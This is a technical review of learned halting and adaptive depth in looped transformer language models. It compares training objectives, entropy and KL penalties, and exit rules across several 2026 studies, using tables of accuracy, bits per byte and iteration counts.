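On BREVO, Moosa and colleagues used linear regression to predict each answer token's expected iterations from features of the graph and of a standard search through it. The two models relied on different information. Removing graph size from the regression lowered the share of variation explained by 28 percentage points for the early model and by 5 for the online model. Each extra level of search depth was associated with 0.30 more iterations in the online model and no change in the early one. The online model also responded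 about three and a half times as strongly as the early model to the number of nodes waiting to be searched.

Both models responded to how many other nodes depend on the current one, so the online model still used the graph's structure. The contrast makes sense because the size of the graph is one of the few clues available before the loop. The regressions cover only correctly solved graphs, about 26,600 for the early model and 1,700 for the online one, and they show only association.

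The early MANO model also did part of the arithmetic while reading the question. Moosa and colleagues fitted a formula for its depth at each question token, which explained about 63% of the variation. Applied to the worked expression, the formula gives:

| Token | + | × | 6 | 9 | − | 4 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted iterations | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The model uses the most iterations on the minus sign, which comes just after 6 × 9 is complete. If a larger subexpression had ended there, the formula would add 0.6 iterations for each extra operation. The model therefore seems to evaluate completed parts of the expression as it goes. These experiments usually measure depth at the answer token, and so miss that computation.

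### Problems larger than those in training

Running longer did not keep the models accurate on larger problems, though it should have if depth followed the steps of a general method. On CLRS-Text, Moosa and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply at input sizes missing from the training data, including sizes between two training sizes, although depth still followed input size. On MANO, both models were nearly perfect up to 16 operations, the largest number in training, and accuracy then dropped steeply. A looped model of fixed depth and an ordinary transformer also failed, although the online model declined somewhat more slowly than the early and fixed-depth ones. The online model's iterations may track the work it has learned to do, but it has not learned arithmetic for expressions of any length.

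*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) uses a graph task with a strict minimum depth. The model must decide whether a path leads from one node to another, and each node can attend only to its neighbours. Information therefore moves at most one edge per iteration, so a path of eight edges needs eight iterations. A looped model was trained on paths of up to five edges, with the number of iterations set externally. It solved paths of up to eight edges when it had enough iterations, but did no better than guessing with one too few.

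Chen then trained a Universal Transformer with ACT on the same problems. Its learned depth rose only from about 3 iterations for one edge to about 4.5 for paths of 8 to 12 edges, where its accuracy was 50%, the level of chance. These figures are for the two nodes in question. Other nodes could keep passing information on after those two had stopped, which explains how the model could still solve most paths of six edges. On nested true-or-false expressions, the same method ran for about 10.2 iterations when about 10 were needed, and scored 91%. Learned depth can thus carry over to larger problems in one task and hardly change in another. ACT has no entropy term, so these results concern learned halting in general.

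Looped models can extrapolate when a halting head does not limit their depth. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow chains of facts, such as from a song to its performer to the performer's spouse. The model stores the facts in its weights and outputs only the last item in the chain. A model trained with eight iterations learned chains of up to 16 facts, and with more iterations at inference it solved chains of up to 24. Adding iterations helped only up to a point, after which the correct answer's lead over the alternatives shrank again.

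### Training without the entropy term

Moosa and colleagues report no run without the KL penalty, so their results cannot show whether the entropy term was necessary. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* includes a direct test on binary addition. The models trained on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and then had to add numbers of 20 to 60 digits. The halting method, called RL-Halting, chooses one depth for the whole problem:

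1. Draw a single stopping iteration from the exit distribution.
2. Train the layers on the prediction from that iteration only.
3. Make that iteration more probable if its loss was better than the recent average, and less probable if it was worse.
4. Add an entropy reward that acts only on the halting head.

| Weight of the entropy reward | Accuracy on longer numbers (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 0.001 | 45.0 |
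| 0.1 | 31.4 |

Without the entropy reward, the exit distribution collapsed onto a few iterations. With a weight of 0.001, it stayed spread out and moved towards later iterations as the numbers got longer. Even this small weight may be enough because the loss on short numbers can approach zero at many depths, so the reward has little to outweigh.

In this table, a problem counts as solved if the prediction is right after any of the iterations tested. The accuracy therefore measures what the layers have learned, regardless of the stopping rule. The entropy reward's gradient stops at the halting head, so the reward can affect the layers only by changing which iterations receive training. On this task, its main benefit was to train the layers at more than one depth. The test covers one task and three entropy weights, and the table does not show how much results varied between runs.

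A PonderNet-style objective averaged 29.4% on the same task, and its standard deviation between runs was 15.1 points, compared with 2.7 for RL-Halting. But more stable training did not always give better results. On an input-copying task, RL-Halting reached 41.3% under its own stopping rule, while training at a random depth within five iterations of the input's length reached 54.4%.

### Separating the states from the exit rule

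A jointly trained halting head both shapes the model's states and chooses where to stop. Popescu and colleagues separated these two roles using MANO expressions with up to ten operations. Their looped models have four layers and run for at most six iterations. One group had no halting head and was trained with the fixed loss weights for every iteration described earlier. After training, a confidence rule stopped the model on each expression once the gap between its two highest-scoring answers was large enough. The other group was trained jointly with a halting head, either linear or a larger one with two layers, and a KL penalty.

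The table gives the average number of iterations needed to reach three levels of accuracy. "Early" means geometric weights or a geometric prior (λp = 0.3), and "equal" means uniform weights or a uniform prior.

| Training | Exit rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, equal | Same depth for all | 4.50 | 6.00 | Never |
| Fixed weights, equal | Confidence | 2.19 | 2.66 | Never |
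| Joint, equal | Linear head | 4.49 | 4.49 | Never |
| Joint, equal | Two-layer head | 4.30 | Never | Never |
| Fixed weights, early | Same depth for all | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights, early | Confidence | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Joint, early | Linear head | 2.80 | Never | Never |
| Joint, early | Two-layer head | 3.58 | Never | Never |

With early fixed weights, the confidence rule reached 99% accuracy at about 1.5 iterations, while stopping every expression at the same iteration took 3.5. The states are the same in both cases, so the saving of about two iterations comes entirely from stopping some expressions sooner than others. The jointly trained linear head with the early prior needed 2.80 iterations to reach 95%, more than the 2.50 that the fixed-weight model needed with the same depth for every expression.

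The figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Popescu and colleagues describe them as averages over three random starts, but 2.50 and 3.50 cannot be averages of three whole numbers, so some are probably averages over two. The differences between methods are much larger than this uncertainty.

#### Is the halting head too simple?

Popescu and colleagues tested whether the weakness lay in the halting head or in the states. They froze the layers and the prediction head of finished models and trained new halting heads on top, which could choose among the states but not change them.

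Both linear and two-layer heads learned to stop early on states from fixed-weight training with almost no loss of accuracy, so the heads had enough capacity. New heads did only about as well as the original ones on states from joint training, so the problem was the states that joint training had produced. One jointly trained model reached only 76.1% accuracy even when every expression ran all six iterations, so no halting head could have brought it near 99%. A fixed-weight model with the same geometric parameter scored 100%.

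The new heads were trained with either PonderNet's objective or labels like those in Ouro's second training stage. The heads trained on labels tended to stop later but were no more accurate for the number of iterations they used. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where such labels made a head slow to stop.

The jointly trained heads gave expressions with more operations a higher probability of stopping at later iterations, but the predictions at those iterations were often not accurate enough to make the extra depth worthwhile. A plot of depth against difficulty would have made these models look successful because it would not have shown the accuracy of their predictions.

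#### How far the result reaches

The comparison does not rule out joint training with a stronger penalty, since a large enough β turns the joint prediction loss into the fixed-weight loss. With the early prior, Popescu and colleagues tried no β above 0.1. Guessing gives a loss of 3.14 nats, so the losses at two iterations can differ by a full nat during training. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the relative probability of the better iteration by about 22,000, which leaves the worse one almost untrained. A larger β might have produced better states, but the exit distribution would then have reflected difficulty less closely, and the model would still have needed another exit rule. With the uniform prior, they tested the linear head with β up to 0.5, and high values gave it an almost constant depth.

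Joint training worked when Popescu and colleagues trained models on the parity task, with strings of up to 40 bits. With a uniform prior, the linear head reached 99.6% accuracy at an average of 1.77 iterations, and fixed weights with a confidence rule reached the same accuracy at 1.30. With the early prior, both reached about 99% accuracy, with the linear head averaging 1.42 iterations and the confidence rule 1.24. The confidence rule kept a small advantage. Most strings needed only one or two iterations, so this task leaves less room for joint training to damage later states.

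Experiments without a halting head support the finding that useful stopping signals can arise without learned halting. In the fixed-weight MANO models, expressions with more operations had higher next-token entropy at almost every iteration. Hidden-state movement between iterations was a much noisier guide. In one model, confidence rules stopped after 1.26 iterations on average, while a rule based on hidden-state movement stopped after 5.80. Kohli and colleagues found a similar weakness in the rule that stops when successive predictions barely differ, which often stopped on their chains of facts while the model's predictions were still uncertain, as in the unsolved expression in the first section. When they also required low next-token entropy, the number of iterations rose with chain length and accuracy improved.

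Chen's results complicate the case for fixed weights, which train a prediction at every iteration. In a wider version of the graph model, training only the last iteration's prediction, with the number of iterations drawn at random, gave 84% accuracy on paths of ten edges. Adding even a small loss at every iteration reduced accuracy to 50%. With that loss, the model scored 69% on paths of twelve edges after a single iteration, too few for information to arrive from the other end of the path. It must have been using statistical clues, perhaps the number of edges in the graph, and Chen argues that learning these clues displaced the real method.

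The two results may be compatible. Popescu and colleagues measured accuracy on expressions no larger than those in training, and a model with four layers per iteration can do useful arithmetic in its first pass. In Chen's task, an early prediction about a long path can only be a guess. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* reports addition experiments in which training at every depth within five iterations of the input's length gave 27.6% accuracy on longer numbers, compared with 22.1% for training only at the depth equal to that length. Training at several depths seems to help when each depth allows enough computation for a good answer, and may do harm when it rewards predictions made too early.

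### From synthetic problems to ordinary text

Moosa and colleagues tested whether depth still follows difficulty in natural language. They added their halting methods to a looped Llama model with eight iterations and trained it further on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school maths questions generated from templates. Its two harder parts add one or two clauses to each question.

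| Questions | Accuracy at fixed depth of 8 (%) | Early model: accuracy (%) | Early model: iterations | Online model: accuracy (%) | Online model: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3 | 45.7 | 6.06 | 43.7 | 4.11 |
| One added clause | 23.5 | 24.1 | 6.00 | 23.0 | 4.11 |
| Two added clauses | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.98 | 5.1 | 4.00 |

Accuracy fell by a factor of about eight from the easiest questions to the hardest, but neither model used more iterations on the harder ones. Both saved computation, and the online model halved its iterations while losing 2.6 points on the original questions. But the test included no model with a fixed depth of four or six, so the saving may come from good predictions at shallow depth rather than from allocation.

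Constant average depth does not prove that the halting heads did not respond to difficulty. If a model writes out its working, it can handle an extra clause with more tokens instead of more iterations per token. Depth could also have increased only at the few tokens where the model does arithmetic, barely changing the average. The models almost always failed on the hardest questions, and more iterations may not have reduced the loss there. In that case, the objective would not have favoured extra iterations.

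The success of confidence rules on MANO may also depend on every expression having exactly one correct answer, which is not true of ordinary text. On MANO, an unsure model has not finished the computation. Before an unpredictable name in ordinary text, a strict confidence rule would use the maximum number of steps without benefit, whereas a halting head could learn to stop. Popescu and colleagues' tests of confidence rules on Ouro, covered in a later section, use multiple-choice questions, which also have one correct answer each.

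The models trained on these tasks are also about a hundred times smaller than Ouro, and most of the tasks require only one answer token, so stopping at the wrong iteration cannot harm later tokens. The benefit of an exit rule also depends on the mix of problems. Popescu and colleagues made each number of operations equally common, which gives an exit rule plenty of variation to exploit. If 5% of the tokens in a text needed six iterations and the rest needed one, perfect allocation would average 1.25 iterations. If almost all the tokens needed three, a fixed depth of three would do nearly as well as perfect allocation.

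## Evidence from models pretrained to compare training losses

Three studies from 2026 tested learned halting on ordinary text by pretraining looped models with different training objectives. Wu and colleagues changed what the prediction loss measures and how strongly a prior constrains the exit distribution. Mishra and colleagues applied the entropy term to the average over a batch rather than to single tokens. In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues penalised a set share of the halting head's outputs and used no entropy term.

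### Predicting four iterations and running eight

Wu and colleagues trained more than 100 models, capped at eight iterations, on 11 to 104 billion tokens depending on model size. Unless stated otherwise, the results here come from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed books, scientific writing and reference data.

Some models used a mixture loss similar to ACT's. These models average a token's eight states, weighted by their exit probabilities, and make one prediction from the average. Others used PonderNet's loss, which scores every iteration separately. Both objectives also penalised each token's divergence from a geometric prior with a mean of 3.1 iterations. For comparison, the researchers trained a headless model, which has the same layers but no halting head. It trains with a random number of iterations, eight on average, and afterwards runs every token for the same number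 of iterations.

At β = 0.01, the halting heads trained with the mixture loss predicted 3.6 to 3.8 iterations on average, but at q = 0.9 tokens actually ran an average of 7.6 to 7.9. In the 370-million-weight model the average was 7.76. Since a token that stops early runs at most seven iterations, at least 76% of tokens must have run all eight. Realised depth had therefore nearly collapsed to the maximum, even though the exit distributions were spread out. The prior alone doesn't explain this, because a token whose exit distribution matched the prior would stop at iteration 6. Training had moved more probability to the last iterations than the prior gives them.

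Lowering the threshold makes tokens stop earlier but harms the predictions. The table shows the 140-million-weight model.

| Threshold q | Realised iterations | BPB, mixture loss | BPB, headless model at the same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.00 | 1.206 | 1.216 |
| 0.9 | 7.86 | 1.207 | 1.216 |
| 0.8 | 6.99 | 1.230 | 1.217 |
| 0.7 | 5.76 | 1.286 | 1.219 |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 1.449 | 1.242 |

The model can save about one iteration before the headless model outperforms it. Its small lead at full depth does not come from halting, because a model trained at a fixed depth of eight matches it. PonderNet's sampling rule averages 3.8 iterations, as predicted, but performs 0.23 BPB worse than the headless model at that depth.

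### Scoring the state at which a token stops

The mixture loss is computed only on the prediction from the average of the states. To measure the effect of this, Wu and colleagues ran all eight iterations and gave the output layers the last state instead of the average. This raised BPB by 0.17 to 0.20 for the models trained with the mixture loss, which is most of the BPB gap between the smallest model and the largest. For the models trained with PonderNet's loss, the same change altered BPB by at most 0.001.

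Repeated training runs also suggest that the mixture loss leaves single states largely unconstrained. At 140 million weights, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0006 BPB when the model read the average of the states and 0.040 BPB when it read only the last state. The added loss from reading only the last state grew with the strength of the prior, from 0.16 BPB at β = 0.01 to 0.55 at β = 0.1 and 0.85 at β = 1.

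### Why early stopping needs a strong prior

PonderNet's loss fixes this problem but doesn't by itself make tokens stop early. At β = 0.01, tokens in the 370-million-weight model ran 6.2 to 6.5 iterations even at q = 0.05. The next table shows why by giving the BPB of 140-million-weight models when every token runs the same number of iterations.

| Iterations | Headless model | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
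|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3818 | 1.7139 | 1.3169 | 1.2608 |
| 2 | 1.2779 | 1.5612 | 1.2456 | 1.2344 |
| 3 | 1.2415 | 1.5015 | 1.2250 | 1.2278 |
| 4 | 1.2266 | 1.4544 | 1.2185 | 1.2261 |
| 8 | 1.2155 | 1.2039 | 1.2154 | 1.2255 |

At β = 0.01, the model predicts much better after eight iterations than after one. The prior's penalty was too weak to keep the exit distribution from shifting, and expected iterations rose from about 3.0 to 4.9 after 1,500 steps and 5.5 after 9,000. As the early iterations lost exit probability, they also received less training signal, and their predictions became worse relative to those of later iterations. By the end of training, going from one iteration to eight lowered the loss by 0.51 BPB, or about 1.4 nats for a four-byte token, compared with a penalty of 0.02 nats.

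At β = 0.1 the entropy term has ten times the weight it has at β = 0.01, which keeps enough probability on the early iterations for them to learn to predict well. Later iterations then have less to add, and the halting head can keep stopping tokens early.

The effects of the loss and the prior depend on each other. When every token runs one iteration, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the PonderNet-loss model by 0.39 BPB but made the mixture-loss model 0.04 BPB worse. On FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web crawl, the same contrast appeared at two to four iterations, but at one iteration both kinds of model improved by almost 0.4 BPB.

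At β = 1, the exit distribution became almost the same for every token, as the theory section's formula predicts for large β. Average realised iterations were 4.00, 3.00 and 2.01 at three thresholds. A useful β must therefore be large enough to train the early iterations but small enough to let the exit distribution vary between tokens.

These runs don't isolate the entropy term, because Wu and colleagues varied it together with the penalty on depth. They tested neither β = 0 nor a uniform prior. Either the entropy term or the depth penalty could have kept the early iterations in training.

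### How much of the gain is allocation

Models trained with PonderNet's loss (β = 0.1, q = 0.3) ran 2.8 to 3.1 iterations on average and beat the headless model at the same depth by 0.020 to 0.025 BPB. This lead could come from how the models allocated iterations across tokens, or from better predictions at shallow depth for every token.

Wu and colleagues separated the effect of allocation from that of good shallow predictions with a shuffle test, the most direct measurement of allocation in any of these studies. They recorded how many iterations each token ran, randomly reassigned those numbers among the tokens, and scored the text again with the same total computation. In the 140-million-weight model, shuffling raised BPB from 1.2202 to 1.2285. The difference of 0.0083 appeared in all three training runs and is about two-fifths of the model's lead. The other three-fifths comes from good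 shallow predictions.

Allocation accounts for less of the lead in a second comparison. Running every token for the same number of iterations, with the same average, raises the loss by only 0.0048 BPB, about a quarter of the lead. The shuffle raises it more because a random mixture of depths is itself worse than a uniform depth. The early iterations reduce the loss most, so cutting one token from three iterations to two raises its loss by more than adding a fourth iteration to another token lowers that token's loss.

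The split also depends on how the headless model was trained. In its original training, only about 4% of sequences ran three or fewer iterations, so it was rarely trained at the depth used in the comparison. The researchers retrained it with an average of four iterations instead of eight, which raised that share to about 43%. Its BPB at three iterations improved from 1.2418 to 1.2264, and the halting model's lead shrank from 0.0205 to 0.0064. Allocation still improves BPB by 0.0048 over a uniform depth, which is three quarters of the remaining lead. Training more often at shallow depth therefore provides most of the original advantage without a halting head.

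The hardest reference to beat is a model trained to run exactly three iterations.

| Weights | Halting model: iterations | Halting model: BPB | Three-iteration model: BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.11 | 1.2196 | 1.2236 |
| 370 million | 2.82 | 1.0908 | 1.0937 |
| 770 million | 2.75 | 1.0171 | 1.0196 |

The halting model scores slightly better in every comparison, but scoring the same weights on a different type of GPU can change BPB by up to 0.0045. The results therefore suggest a small advantage but don't establish one. These scores also come from processing whole texts at once. During text generation, batching removes most of the halting model's lead over the original headless model, as the section on inference cost explains.

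Learned halting could improve BPB only slightly. At 140 million weights, a model trained for eight iterations beats one trained for three by only 0.019 BPB. If stopping a token early is never better than running it to the cap, a halting head that averages three iterations can beat the three-iteration model by at most 0.019 BPB. Raising the cap to 16 made little difference. With PonderNet's loss, the iterations after the sixth improved BPB by less than 0.001 in total.

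BPB may understate the value of depth, because it averages over all the text, while whether an answer is right can depend on a few tokens. For example, the later iterations of Marchenko and colleagues' model greatly improved its GSM8K score. Wu and colleagues also ran benchmarks, but the scores were too noisy to tell their models apart.

### Which tokens get more iterations

The shuffle test shows that the chosen depths carry information about the tokens. Wu and colleagues sorted tokens into fifths by their loss at the cap to find out what kind of information this is. The table gives the results for the 140-million-weight model at β = 0.1 and q = 0.3.

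| Tokens by final loss | Average iterations | Loss removed between iterations 1 and 8 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.28 | 0.06 |
| Second | 3.08 | 0.29 |
| Middle | 3.33 | 0.34 |
| Fourth | 3.40 | 0.24 |
| Highest fifth | 3.48 | 0.12 |

The easiest tokens stop about one iteration sooner than the others. The highest-loss tokens use the most iterations, even though extra iterations help them less than they help the three groups in between. Across tokens, depth has a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the final loss but only about 0.2 with how much depth reduces the loss. Rare tokens also use more iterations than frequent ones.

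This is surprising, because the objective rewards depth only to the extent that it lowers the loss. It happens possibly because the halting head is a single linear layer that reads the token's current state, and the next token's uncertainty is probably easier to predict from that state than whether another iteration would help. The resulting waste is small at this depth. For tokens that stopped at iteration 3, the third iteration lowered the loss by 0.028 nats, and the next five together would have lowered it by only another 0.011.

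### Penalising the batch average

Mishra and colleagues argue that Ouro's entropy term works against allocation because it pushes every token, easy or hard, towards a spread-out exit distribution. When the KL penalty applies to the batch average instead, a token's exit distribution can be concentrated on one depth, as long as the average stays close to the prior.

A standard identity makes the difference exact. Let p̄ be the average of the exit distributions of N tokens. The average divergence of the tokens from p̄ is

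$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{i,t} \ln \frac{p_{i,t}}{\bar p_t}$$

Splitting the logarithm gives two sums. The one with ln p for each token is minus the average entropy, and the one with ln p̄ adds up to the entropy of the average. Therefore

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) + I$$

I is the mutual information between token and depth, which measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about where it stops. It is zero when every token has the same exit distribution, and it reaches ln T when each token has a single certain exit depth and all T depths are equally common. The table applies the identity to invented batches with a depth cap of four.

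| Batch | Average entropy | Mutual information | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token spread evenly over four iterations | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| A quarter of the tokens certain of each iteration | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Half certain of iteration 1, half of iteration 4 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Every token certain of iteration 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ouro's entropy term rewards only the first column of numbers. It gives no reward to the second batch, in which depth varies as much as it can between tokens, or to complete collapse. A reward on the batch average rewards the first two batches equally and gives no reward to collapse.

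For any prior π, the identity becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \pi) + I$$

The per-token penalty therefore equals the batch penalty plus β times the mutual information in nats. Allocation requires mutual information, so the per-token penalty directly discourages allocation.

Removing the tax doesn't add a reward, because the batch penalty treats uncertainty within tokens and variation between them as equivalent. The prediction loss decides between them. Differentiating the batch objective shows that, at its minimum, each token puts its probability only on the iterations with the smallest value of

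$$\ell_i^{(t)} + \beta \ln \frac{\bar p_t}{\pi_t}$$

The second term is a penalty on each iteration that is the same for all tokens. It is positive for an iteration that the batch uses more than the prior allows and negative for one that it uses less. For each token, the sum of the terms is usually lowest at a single iteration, so the token's exit distribution becomes sharp.

The next table shows this calculation for an invented batch with a uniform prior and β = 0.1. The batch uses the four iterations in the proportions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so their penalties are −0.092, −0.022, 0.018 and 0.047 nats. Three of the tokens come from the theory section.

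| Token | Share of batch | Losses | Per-token penalty: stops at (q = 0.5) | Batch penalty: stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10% | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Single gain | 20% | 3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Two gains | 30% | 3.0, 2.4, 2.2, 2.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Steady gain | 40% | 3.0, 2.5, 2.3, 2.2 | 4 | 4 |

Every token has the same loss under both penalties, but the average depth is 3.3 iterations with the per-token penalty and 3.0 with the batch penalty. With the batch penalty, the flat token stops after iteration 1, because the batch underuses that iteration and stopping there incurs the lowest penalty.

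If every token in a batch were flat, the batch penalty with a uniform prior would still spread them over all four iterations, and some would run to the cap without benefit. In this it resembles the routers of Bae and colleagues, which fix the share of tokens at each depth. But the batch penalty applies only in training and over about half a million tokens at once, so an easy text can still use less computation than a hard one at inference.

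### Testing the batch penalty

Mishra and colleagues compared the two penalties in looped models with 160 million parameters, 12 layers and at most four iterations. They trained every model on the same 20 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in the same order, and tried the uniform, geometric and Poisson priors from the theory section. To measure how much depth varies, they counted the pairs of neighbouring tokens whose depths differed by at least two iterations.

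| Prior | Penalty on each token | Penalty on the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.9% | 13.2% |
| Geometric | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Poisson | 0.2% | 19.2% |

With the per-token penalty, most tokens stopped at iteration 3 or 4. During the run with the Poisson prior, many tokens moved from 4 to 3 within a short period. The threshold rule can cause this when tokens have similar exit distributions. If every token has about 0.49 of its probability on the first three iterations, all of them run to iteration 4 at q = 0.5. Raising this probability by 0.02 makes them all stop at iteration 3. With the batch penalty, each token's distribution was sharp, so the threshold mattered much less and the depths changed gradually during training.

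Both Poisson models averaged roughly three iterations, so the batch penalty changed which tokens received more iterations without reducing total computation. Early stopping also raised the batch-penalty model's perplexity at first, until the researchers trained it with the gaps that stopped tokens leave in the key-value cache. The section on inference cost covers this method.

The evidence that these depths follow difficulty is one of the study's weakest parts. Mishra and colleagues inspected a few samples and report that the shallow tokens are easy ones, such as commas, spaces and obvious words. In the passage they print, the model runs one iteration at "lack", "part" and "result", where the next tokens are "of", "of" and a comma. It runs four iterations on most of the commas, presumably because many words could follow. The depth seems to match how predictable the next token is, which resembles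 Wu and colleagues' finding that depth follows total loss. A single passage can't show whether the extra iterations help, and the study has no shuffle test.

The runs also cover only one small model size. β rose so slowly that it stayed at or below 0.02 for the first half of training, and none of the models fully matched its prior.

A per-token penalty does not always make depth uniform. Wu and colleagues used one with β = 0.1 and still found useful allocation in their shuffle test. On artificial grammars, Moosa and colleagues found that depth varied from token to token under a per-token entropy term. The penalty on mutual information I is βI, so allocation can survive when it lowers the loss by more than that amount. When Wu and colleagues used β = 1, the penalty for the same mutual information was ten times as large, and the variation disappeared. Mishra and colleagues see the same uniformity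 in the released Ouro models, which the next section examines.

### Stopping a set share of tokens

Song and colleagues built AdaPonderLM on PonderLM, a looped model with a fixed number of iterations. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The transformer processes the text and predicts a probability for every possible next token.
2. The model averages the vocabulary's input vectors, weighted by these probabilities.
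3. A small gate network, separate for each iteration, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token.
4. If this number is below 0.0001, the token halts for good, and later iterations reuse its keys and values.
5. Otherwise, the model multiplies the average from step 2 by the gate's output and adds it to the token's input for the next iteration.

For the first 20,000 of 50,000 training steps, the model minimises only its prediction loss. It then also minimises the mean of the smallest gate outputs, pooled over all tokens and iterations. The share of outputs included in this mean rises from zero to 10%. The penalty therefore pushes down only the gate outputs that are already low. There is no exit distribution or entropy term.

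The table compares AdaPonderLM with PonderLM, which always uses four times the computation of a single pass. Accuracy is the average over nine benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Weights | AdaPonderLM: computation | AdaPonderLM: perplexity | PonderLM: perplexity | AdaPonderLM: accuracy (%) | PonderLM: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.8× | 14.32 | 14.40 | – | – |
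| 410 million | 3.8× | 9.87 | 9.72 | 44.3 | 45.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.7× | 6.82 | 6.82 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| 2.8 billion | 3.8× | 6.21 | 6.21 | 59.6 | 60.4 |

Song and colleagues describe the saving as about 10%, but these figures imply 5 to 7.5%. Perplexity is nearly unchanged, and accuracy is 0.6 to 1.0 points lower. The two larger models started from trained PonderLM models instead of from scratch.

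In one of the paper's own tests, a fixed depth did as well as a learned one. A 70-million-weight model with gates, which ran five iterations and skipped about 10% of the token computations, had a loss of 2.729. The model without gates had a loss of 2.725 at five iterations and 2.728 at four. Running every token for four iterations therefore gave almost the same loss with less computation.

Song and colleagues compared the learned schedule with two fixed schedules at equal computation. One fixed schedule keeps a constant share of tokens from each iteration to the next, and the other keeps a geometrically falling share. The learned schedule had the lowest loss, and they conclude that the gates send computation to the right tokens. But all three schedules used the gate outputs to choose which tokens to halt, so the comparison tests how many tokens should halt at each iteration. Testing whether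 the gates pick the right tokens would require halting the same number at random, as in the shuffle test.

The gates respond to difficulty in some sense. Tokens that halted at the second iteration averaged a loss of about 1.0 nats, the lowest of any group, while those that halted at the fourth averaged about 2.5. As in the other two studies, this comparison uses total loss, so it doesn't show how much the extra iterations helped.

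### Collapse to the first or the last iteration

To prevent collapse, AdaPonderLM uses a separate gate for each iteration and penalises only the lowest share of gate outputs. When Song and colleagues used a single gate for all iterations, training often ended with either every token halting at the first iteration or almost none halting at all. Applying the penalty to all gate outputs made this worse.

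With ACT, the direction depends on the size of the time penalty. Wu and colleagues trained 140-million-weight models with seven values of this penalty. At the two lowest, tokens ran almost all eight iterations. At the three highest, every token stopped at the first iteration for thresholds of 0.95 and below. Depth varied only at the two values in between, and even there the headless model matched them once the average fell to about 6.5 iterations.

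When the penalty on depth is weak or absent, it is harder to predict whether exits will shift earlier or later. Without warm-up, Wu and colleagues' exit distributions drifted towards the last iterations at β = 0.01, while Marchenko and colleagues' model collapsed onto the first at β = 0.05. These experiments differ in cap, prior, optimiser and architecture, and Wu and colleagues also discouraged large changes in state between iterations. It is unknown which of these differences matters. Marchenko and colleagues saw shallow collapse again in a larger model during reinforcement learning, when the reward could change the exit probabilities directly.

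Later iterations can also stop contributing, as they did in Mishra and colleagues' runs at a constant β of 0.1. The loss is then the same at every depth, which leaves the exit distribution at the prior. Because that distribution looks healthy, monitoring it as Marchenko and colleagues recommend would not detect the failure, but checking the loss at each iteration would.

*LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) reports similar stagnation in a three-layer looped model with ordinary early exits. Its perplexity was 11.66 after four iterations and 11.60 after eight, an improvement of about 0.005 nats. A looped model trained only to run eight iterations reached 10.91. The LoopFormer model has no halting head. The user chooses one number of iterations for all tokens, and the model is trained so that short runs end in nearly the same state as the full run. Its perplexity at eight iterations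 was 10.28. A model can therefore predict well at several depths without a halting head, but it cannot then vary the number of iterations by token.

Another approach is to train the iterations before adding the halting head. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) did this with looped versions of Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. The models were first trained at a fixed depth, with only the last iteration scored. Ouro's halting head was then added, along with its per-token entropy term to prevent premature collapse to one depth. The last iteration has a large advantage when the head is added, so the danger in this set-up is collapse to the greatest depth.

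Marchenko and colleagues needed a larger β to fix shallow collapse, whereas Mishra and colleagues had to start with β near zero, because the two failures have different causes. A larger β rewards spread more strongly, which can move probability back to later iterations when the exit distribution has collapsed onto iteration 1. In Mishra and colleagues' model, the same reward probably trained the later iterations to do nothing.

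## Evidence from exit depths in finished models

Researchers can freeze a trained model's weights, count where tokens stop, and compare exit rules on the same predictions. In the released Ouro models, most tokens stop at iteration 2 or 3, and simple post-hoc rules do about as well as the halting head. Models trained without a halting head also settle at different depths on different tokens, but a token that settles late doesn't always gain from the extra iterations.

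### Where Ouro's tokens stop

Mishra and colleagues recorded exit depths for prompt and generated tokens in their benchmark tests of Ouro. Most tokens stopped at iteration 2 or 3, depending on the threshold q, and almost none at iteration 1. At q = 0.3, the Thinking models stopped at iteration 2 on nearly all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated ones. The table gives the average depth of generated tokens when the prompt runs at full depth.

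| Model | q = 0.3 | q = 0.45 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 2.39 | – | 3.05 |
| 2.6B | 2.21 | – | 3.03 |
| 1.4B-Thinking | 2.30 | 2.50 | 2.92 |
| 2.6B-Thinking | 2.24 | 2.45 | 2.83 |

In the Thinking models, about two thirds of the increase in exit depth between q = 0.3 and q = 0.5 comes after 0.45. Many tokens must therefore have a running total of exit probability just below one half, most likely after iteration 2, so a small increase in q moves them to the next iteration.

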